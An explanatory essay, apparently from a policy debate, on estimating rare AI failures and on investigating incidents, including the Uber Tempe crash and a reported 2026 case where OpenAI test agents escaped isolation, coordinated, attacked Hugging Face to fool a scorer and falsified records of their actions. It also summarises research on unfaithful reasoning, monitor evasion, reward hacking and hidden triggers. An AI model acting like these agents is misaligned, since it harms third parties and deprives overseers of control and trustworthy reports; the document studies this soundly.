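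For each model and distribution, the researchers generally chose 256 tokens whose true probabilities, measured by running the model about 4.3 billion times, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

Both importance-sampling methods used gradients to find changes to the input that would raise the score of the chosen token. The simpler method treated each position in the text separately, choosing tokens more often if they were likely to raise the score. The other took a random walk through possible texts, replacing one token at a time and favouring changes that raised the score. Wu and Hilton adapted it from a program that searches for jailbreaks. Because it scores whole texts, it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

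Neither activation method needs a failing input. The cruder one measures how far the chosen token's score falls below the highest score and assumes that this gap follows a bell curve. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, starts with the list of activations that each input produces just before the model calculates its output. It finds the direction in which the smallest change, relative to the usual variation, would produce the chosen token. It then splits each list into a part along that direction, a, and the remainder, b.

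The next step is to combine the a from each run with the b from all the other runs. This turns 65,000 real lists into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. A sorting trick avoids having to check them all. Suppose an output requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each of which occurs once in 10,000 runs. If the two are independent, they occur together once in 100 million runs, so 65,000 runs would almost certainly miss the combination. But those runs would contain six or seven examples of each part, and combining them gives about 43 artificial failures out of 4.3 billion, or one in 100 million.

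Wu and Hilton scored each method with a loss of p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. This suits a safety regulator, for whom underestimates are more dangerous. They also measured errors on a logarithmic scale, which we used to derive the last column below.

| Method | Average loss, one layer | Two layers | Four layers | Typical error, four layers |
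|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | Factor of 14 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | Factor of 12 |
| Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | Factor of 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | Factor of 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | Factor of 5 |

Importance sampling performed best on average for every model, and the decomposition trailed the random walk by more in models with more layers. The ranking varied with the kind of text. On Spanish words, for instance, the decomposition beat the random walk for all three models.

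All these scores somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A regulator studying a failure nobody has seen would have no such probabilities to fit, except perhaps for more common events.

An explanation-based estimate can be no more accurate than the simplified account of the network it relies on. When the decomposition was given far more than 65,000 runs, its accuracy improved and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the assumption of independence was the problem. If an unusual b were 100 times as likely when a was unusual, the probability in the example above would be one in a million, and the decomposition would underestimate it a hundredfold however many runs it used.

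The decomposition was also a very limited explanation, since it used only the last layer. Hilton hopes better methods will use the intermediate layers. He adds that the distinction between the two families is somewhat arbitrary, because gradients also depend on a model's internals. A regulator would therefore need white-box access to use even the winning methods.

Importance sampling cannot work in some cases. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. No feasible search can find an input that produces a given output, but anyone who knows that the function scrambles its input thoroughly can estimate the output's probability as 2^−256. For this reason, the center is more interested in activation methods, even though they performed worse than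 importance sampling. It acknowledges that it did not try the most advanced forms of importance sampling.

### Calculating the probability from the weights

In May 2026, the center's researchers reported a method that runs no inputs through the network. The simplest case shows why this is possible. Suppose a unit adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another, and the two inputs independently follow the standard bell curve. The sum follows the same curve, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A table of the bell curve then shows that the output exceeds 3 about once in 740 inputs and 5 about once in 3.5 million.

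Real networks are harder because each layer also applies a step such as replacing negative numbers with zero, which distorts the curve. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track this distortion with cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages of the units, and the second describe how pairs of units vary together. Higher cumulants measure departures from the bell curve, such as lopsidedness. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.

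The researchers tested this on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, and defined the rare event as a value above 3 in the last of these layers. They compared the method with ordinary sampling of about 5,700 runs, which took a similar amount of computing. For events rarer than one in 5,700, ordinary sampling did worse than always guessing zero. For events with a probability of roughly one in 570,000, the new method's typical error was below 30%. It beat every alternative they tried until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

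This comes closest to what the center hoped for in 2024, because the estimate is derived from how the network works, so no one has to find a failure first. But the networks had random weights, and the method's guarantees apply only to such networks. Training adds structure that would make the calculation unreliable. Hidden triggers and harmful aims are structure of this kind, so the method would be least reliable for the failures that a safety regulator most needs to detect. Depth is also a problem, since the most detailed version the researchers tested did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

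Wu and colleagues expect to need a record of how training shaped the weights in order to handle trained networks. They conjecture that, with such a record, calculation can match any estimate sampling can provide. They call this conjecture bold because it implies that someone could predict how often one chess program beats another without having them play. If the conjecture is right, regulators who want such estimates would have to demand training records as well as weights.

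The result would still be a number and a long table of cumulants, and a regulator could not learn from either why the network fails. But the calculation might help developers prevent the failure. It shows how each weight affects the estimated probability, so they could train a network to lower that probability without producing an example of the failure. The researchers used the same principle to train one small random network to imitate another. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

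### Steering a model towards harm

Importance sampling already works on trained language models large enough to be useful. Angell and colleagues generated 10,000 answers per request to measure how often unlikely random outputs are harmful. They also estimated those probabilities with less computation by sampling from an unsafe version of the model.

The researchers create the unsafe version by activation steering. They collect examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, record the model's activations on each set, and subtract the safe average from the unsafe one. Adding a multiple of the difference to the model's activations makes harmful answers more common. For each harmful answer, the weight is the probability that the original model would write that exact text divided by the probability that the steered model would.

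With strong steering, the model may write harmful answers that the original would almost never give. Those answers have weights close to zero, so they add little to the estimate. The researchers therefore kept the two models similar. They could blend the models' probabilities for each token, or steer only the start of an answer and let the original model finish it. A program chose the settings after trying them on a tenth of the requests.

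Estimates from 1,000 steered answers per request generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers. For some requests, 500 steered answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. A sample of 500 ordinary answers would contain no harmful one about 95% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and it reduced the number of answers needed by the most when these were rare.

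The comparison with ordinary sampling left out every request that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary samples. It therefore provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000, although the researchers report some estimates below one in a billion. Those estimates depend on the steered model failing in the main ways the original could.

Small changes in wording also greatly changed the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to get around the safety training. For a request about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully was less than one in a million with the original wording, but 19% with the worst rewording. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. A regulator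 who tested only one wording could therefore get a precise estimate that doesn't predict the risk when a user words the request differently.

Steering uses the model's internals without explaining much about them. The steering vector separates safe from unsafe behaviour, but it does not show why one wording succeeds and another fails. Steering may still be the most practical of these methods for supervision, because once a regulator has the model's weights and examples of the harm from which to build the vector, it needs only a list of requests and a program to judge the answers. Because it depends on such examples, steering suits a known danger, such as instructions for fraud, much better than an unknown one.

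### Forecasts from near misses

A regulator who has tested a model on a thousand questions may want to know about the worst result in the next million. Jones and colleagues measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each test question, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities, much as engineers estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They found that these highest probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases.

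Let p be the probability of harm for one question. The method converts it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ, a branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for high scores,

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose that the fitted line gives a probability of 10^−8 for the worst question in 100 and 10^−4 for the worst in 1,000. The exponent halves each time the number of questions grows tenfold, so the forecast is:

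| Number of questions | Probability of harm for the worst question |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% |

Testing one answer to each of 1,000 questions would probably find no harmful answers, but the forecast shows a clear risk of harm across a million questions.

Jones and colleagues tried this on four models from Anthropic, using questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the question-set sizes they tried, they were that close 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the ten highest,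 gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, because measuring the probability of any harmful answer would have taken too many samples. The steering method could estimate that broader probability. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst probability among the other 70%, with good results. However, they split the rewordings at random, so almost every original request had rewordings in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method works on new wordings of familiar requests, which are easier to predict than new requests.

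The forecast also assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same distribution, and it may fail even if they do. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) considers a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to appear in real use. If the common prompts reveal nothing about the rare kind, no method of extrapolating from them can help.

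They found a similar problem in practice when they took real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. It was about 60 times too low in one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error.

They change the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use. They use the small set to forecast the highest risks in the large one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. A few prompts were specially designed attacks, so rare that a test set usually contained none. The training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor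 of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training or for correcting the forecast afterwards.

The advantage was smaller for an agent that had to cross a grid while avoiding rare traps. The method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, while training the agent to do better cut it by a factor of 15. The method did better only when the researchers also corrected the forecasts afterwards, with a factor of 52 compared with 26.

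A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one version of the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum left out the safeguard that stops training from raising any risk score. The forecasts became much more accurate, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the safeguard, training greatly lowered the worst risk. A regulator who rewarded firms for accurate forecasts would therefore also have to limit the level of risk.

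Neither forecasting method explains why a model fails. Jones and colleagues' version needs little access to the model, since a regulator could use an interface that reports each token's probability. The training version needs the developer's cooperation and, more importantly, enough tasks to include the rare kind. The new tasks that Schwarzer and Niekum tested were all of kinds they had trained on. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the language-model scores measured only the first token of a reply.

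They offer a reason to prefer forecasts to importance sampling, which causes many failures on purpose. This is fairly safe if the failure is text that nobody reads, but for an agent that can make payments or run programs, the investigator would have to be sure that the test environment was isolated.

### Specifying the failure and the inputs

Every method here needs a definition of failure that a computer can apply. The Alignment Research Center suggests that this is less restrictive than it sounds. For example, an investigator could say that a model "writes faulty code" if GPT-4 ends its answer with yes when asked whether the code contains any bugs. A regulator could define fraudulent advice or dangerous medical instructions in the same way, by specifying which model to ask and what to ask it.

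The estimate is then the probability that the judge flags an output. As with the automatic judge that scored the 10,000 answers per request, even rare mistakes by the judge can outnumber real failures, and better sampling can't correct this. The regulator would have to check a sample of the flagged outputs by hand. Importance sampling makes this possible because it produces actual examples, whereas a calculation from the weights or a forecast beyond the test set doesn't.

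Credit models are easier to handle because a regulator can list the fields in an application, state how they vary together, and define a failure as a predicted risk below 5% for a borrower whose risk is 90% according to a trusted reference model. None of these studies tested a credit model, but importance sampling would work the same way as in the example above.

The harder choice would be how much probability to give rare economic conditions. Suppose the model fails for one applicant in 1,000 during a crash and never otherwise. The overall probability of failure is one in 50,000 if a crash has a 2% chance, and one in 10,000 if it has a 10% chance. No analysis of the model can settle how likely a crash is, so the regulator would do better to ask for the failure rate during a crash and judge the chance of a crash separately.

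Nobody can write down a comparable distribution for everything people might ask a chatbot. Recorded conversations describe past use, but a new way of misusing the model could spread within days. An audience member asked Hilton why a probability measured on ordinary inputs should be informative about hostile ones. He replied that anyone who trains a model against attacks faces much the same problem, because testers always have to imagine plausible situations.

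Testers can widen the input distribution until it includes almost anything, but the probability of failure they calculate then no longer estimates how often the model will fail in use. Five random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would match a saboteur's five-token trigger with a probability of about 3 in 10^24, regardless of how often the saboteur will use it. The regulator would need to know only that the probability of failure is higher than it would be for a model without the trigger. Sampling could not show this unless the investigator already had some clue to the trigger, and the forecasts would miss it if no test question was close to the trigger. A calculation from the weights might show it, once such calculations work on trained networks.

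## Do explanations help once a severe failure has happened?

Explanations are more useful after a severe failure than before it, because investigators then know which input to examine. They can ask why the system failed on that input and what else would make it fail in the same way. After a fatal crash in 2018, investigators used logs and design information to work out why the system had failed. After AI agents hacked a company in 2026, investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which revealed reasons for their actions that a log of those actions could not show. But written reasoning often leaves out what drove a model's behaviour. Finding further failures has also proved much harder than explaining one that has already happened.

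### What an incident changes

Before a failure, an auditor has to search a huge set of inputs for a dangerous one. In the earlier SHAP example, only an explanation of a faulty decision could reveal the dangerous account code. Once a borrower with that code defaults, the auditor knows which decision to explain.

The investigator can also run experiments on the failing case. Suppose the hospital program from the first section, which enters 999 kilograms when a patient's weight is missing, causes an overdose. The investigator can change one field of the patient's record at a time and rerun the program. If filling in the weight makes the dose normal, the empty field was a cause.

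The second question requires a more general diagnosis than "this patient's weight was missing", which is true but doesn't help protect anyone else. If the hospital knows that the program gives an overdose whenever the weight is missing, it can find every patient at risk. An investigator who suspects default values in general might also find an equally dangerous one in another field.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

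On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. A computer was driving, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, asked Uber for the car's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

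| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | What path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane and not moving, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
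| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car detected the woman early enough to stop, when it was roughly 110 metres away, judging by the recorded speeds. A car travelling at 44 mph needs about 28 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber's system allowed. But the system recognised the emergency only when the car was about 22 metres away.

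The design information explained the delay. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore kept treating the woman as a new object, with no history to show that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Once the system detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber had designed it to do to prevent violent braking after false alarms. It then sounded an alarm and began to slow the car, which hit her at 39 mph. The braking was gradual because the designers had reserved the hardest braking for collisions that the car could still avoid.

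This reconstruction did not depend on an explanation method such as feature attribution. The system recorded the result of each step, and Uber could state the rules that connected the steps, so the investigators could follow the decision much as the pharmacist followed the dose formula. The timeline does not show which details of the laser data made the classification keep changing. Feature attribution might have helped identify those details, but Uber could make an important repair without knowing them, because a system that stores an object's past positions can predict its path even when the classification changes.

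Volvo and Uber each tested what would have prevented the crash. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations in the woman's speed and angle of crossing. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. Both companies were testing their own products. Uber's simulation also covered only the crash that had prompted the repairs, so it could not show whether similar faults remained.

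Uber's road testing had given little warning. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. None of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. The rule about discarding positions was a better warning, because anyone reading it could have asked what would happen to an object whose classification kept changing. But Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

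The software was also only part of why the crash happened, so even a perfect account of it would not have fully explained the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill by having each agent break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a code as proof. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

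OpenAI had the agents' chains of thought, which were more informative, and let three outside researchers read them, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

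The agents' reasoning changed the explanation for their actions. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that they were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym would score them. The agents had already worked out how to produce the codes without completing their tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to check the records of their actions and disqualify cheats, so they looked for ways to fool it.

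As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the codes. If the agents' reasoning accurately reflected their motives, hundreds of them attacked a company largely to get past a check that did not exist. Investigators could hardly have learned this from a log of the agents' actions.

The two accounts of the motive differ less than they appear to. An AI model reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records. Scoring was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on solutions.

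Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside the limits of their task. One continued anyway, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The task may have been impossible, because the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. An AI-run search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

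### What remained uncertain

OpenAI granted the access and set many of its terms. It chose the dates under investigation, agreed with the researchers on seven questions in advance, and could remove non-public information from their report. It did not pay them but gave them computing credits, of which they used about $400,000 worth. They worked on its premises for six days over three visits. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB, by contrast, investigates under a mandate from Congress.

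The findings changed once the researchers had fuller evidence. During the first two visits, they had at most about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected and which contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit they received a nearly complete set, and only then learned that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. They found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The false entries were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out that they had missed more skilful falsification.

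Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of the material. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

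Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, so the researchers could not check the agents' stated motive by questioning the model or running it again. With access, they could have repeated the test after telling the agents that nobody would read the records of their actions. If the stated motive was correct, the agents should then have lost much of their interest in Hugging Face. Without that experiment, the finding about motive depends on whether the agents' reasoning reflected what drove them.

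### Does written reasoning show what drove the output?

Unlike the other explanations in this debate, a chain of thought is part of the computation, because the model writes it before answering and then uses it as input. The written steps can be necessary for reaching the answer, as they are for a person doing long division on paper. They can also resemble the reasoning of someone who has already made a decision and could write any justification for it.

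In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note giving the supposed answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where cheating could earn rewards. The models learned to cheat almost every time, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned the cheating in less than 2% of cases.

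Given these figures, the lack of any mention of a factor is weak evidence that it played no part. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain factor caused a failure. If models mention such a factor 25% of the time when it matters, and never when it doesn't, finding no mention lowers the probability only to about 43%. Finding no mention across many transcripts is stronger evidence. If ten agents independently had the same motive, the chance that none would mention it is about 6% at a 25% rate of mention, but about 82% at a 2% rate. The rate therefore affects how much can be inferred from Wijk and colleagues' finding that the agents rarely wrote about hiding from humans.

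A mention in a model's written reasoning is stronger evidence than an omission, especially when the task is too hard to complete without written steps. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested whether models could hide their intentions on such tasks. They generally could only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. The hints in Chen and colleagues' experiment were mostly simple enough to use without written reasoning, whereas a hacking campaign that lasts for days takes far more planning.

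A model's written reasoning can also reveal misconduct that its actions alone do not. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks. A second model caught 95% of one kind of cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only actions and outputs. But when the researchers trained the first model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A developer that trains a model this way can therefore remove the evidence an investigator would need.

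The Hugging Face transcripts support the case for using reasoning as evidence. Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them, so they could compare much of what the agents wrote with what the agents did. They also searched for agents that planned to manipulate their own reasoning and found none, even though many were interested in falsifying the records of their actions. The researchers are not sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning.

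Future investigators may be able to learn less from a model's reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was harder to monitor. A month earlier, the company had made chain-of-thought monitoring part of its response to the Hugging Face incident.

### From one failure to the next

OpenAI's experience before the attack shows that a correct diagnosis can fail to prevent the next incident. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training received a task that depended on files it could not reach and tried to get around the network restrictions. Within days, agents were leaving one another messages on an internal software server. In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained control of that server. Staff traced a security alert on 27 June to the test and found the messages, but advised that the test could continue.

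The server failed on 4 July. Staff then found the weakness the agents had used, blocked it and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began using a different weakness.

The staff had correctly identified how the agents got in, but had not addressed why they kept trying. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the response did not see the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several warning signs. A broader diagnosis, such as "agents with impossible tasks search for any way to pass and help one another do it", would have applied to the new weakness as well as the old one. OpenAI could have tested this by giving agents impossible tasks in a more secure environment. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, but it was already in the transcripts from May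 and June.

The deeper cause may be the model's training. OpenAI notes that the research model trained during the period when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through the server. It may have learned to do both, and if so, other models trained in that period could behave similarly. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that investigations should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions.

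Uber's diagnosis was more general. Uber's repair preserves the history of any object whose classification changes, so it may have prevented crashes involving cyclists or animals as well as pedestrians. However, the NTSB's account of the repairs does not include another dangerous case found this way. The NTSB also recommended new requirements for other companies that test self-driving systems, according to a letter from the road-safety regulator NHTSA (2020). Those requirements could make other cars safer even if nobody finds the particular faults in those cars.

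Neither investigation documents a regulator using the diagnosis of one severe failure to find another before it happened, and there is no well-known example elsewhere in AI regulation. The closest parallel is the pneumonia research. Researchers who already knew of the asthma rule found similar patterns for two other conditions before any patient was harmed. They had a graph of each feature's effect, but people investigating a large language model have no comparable set of graphs to check.
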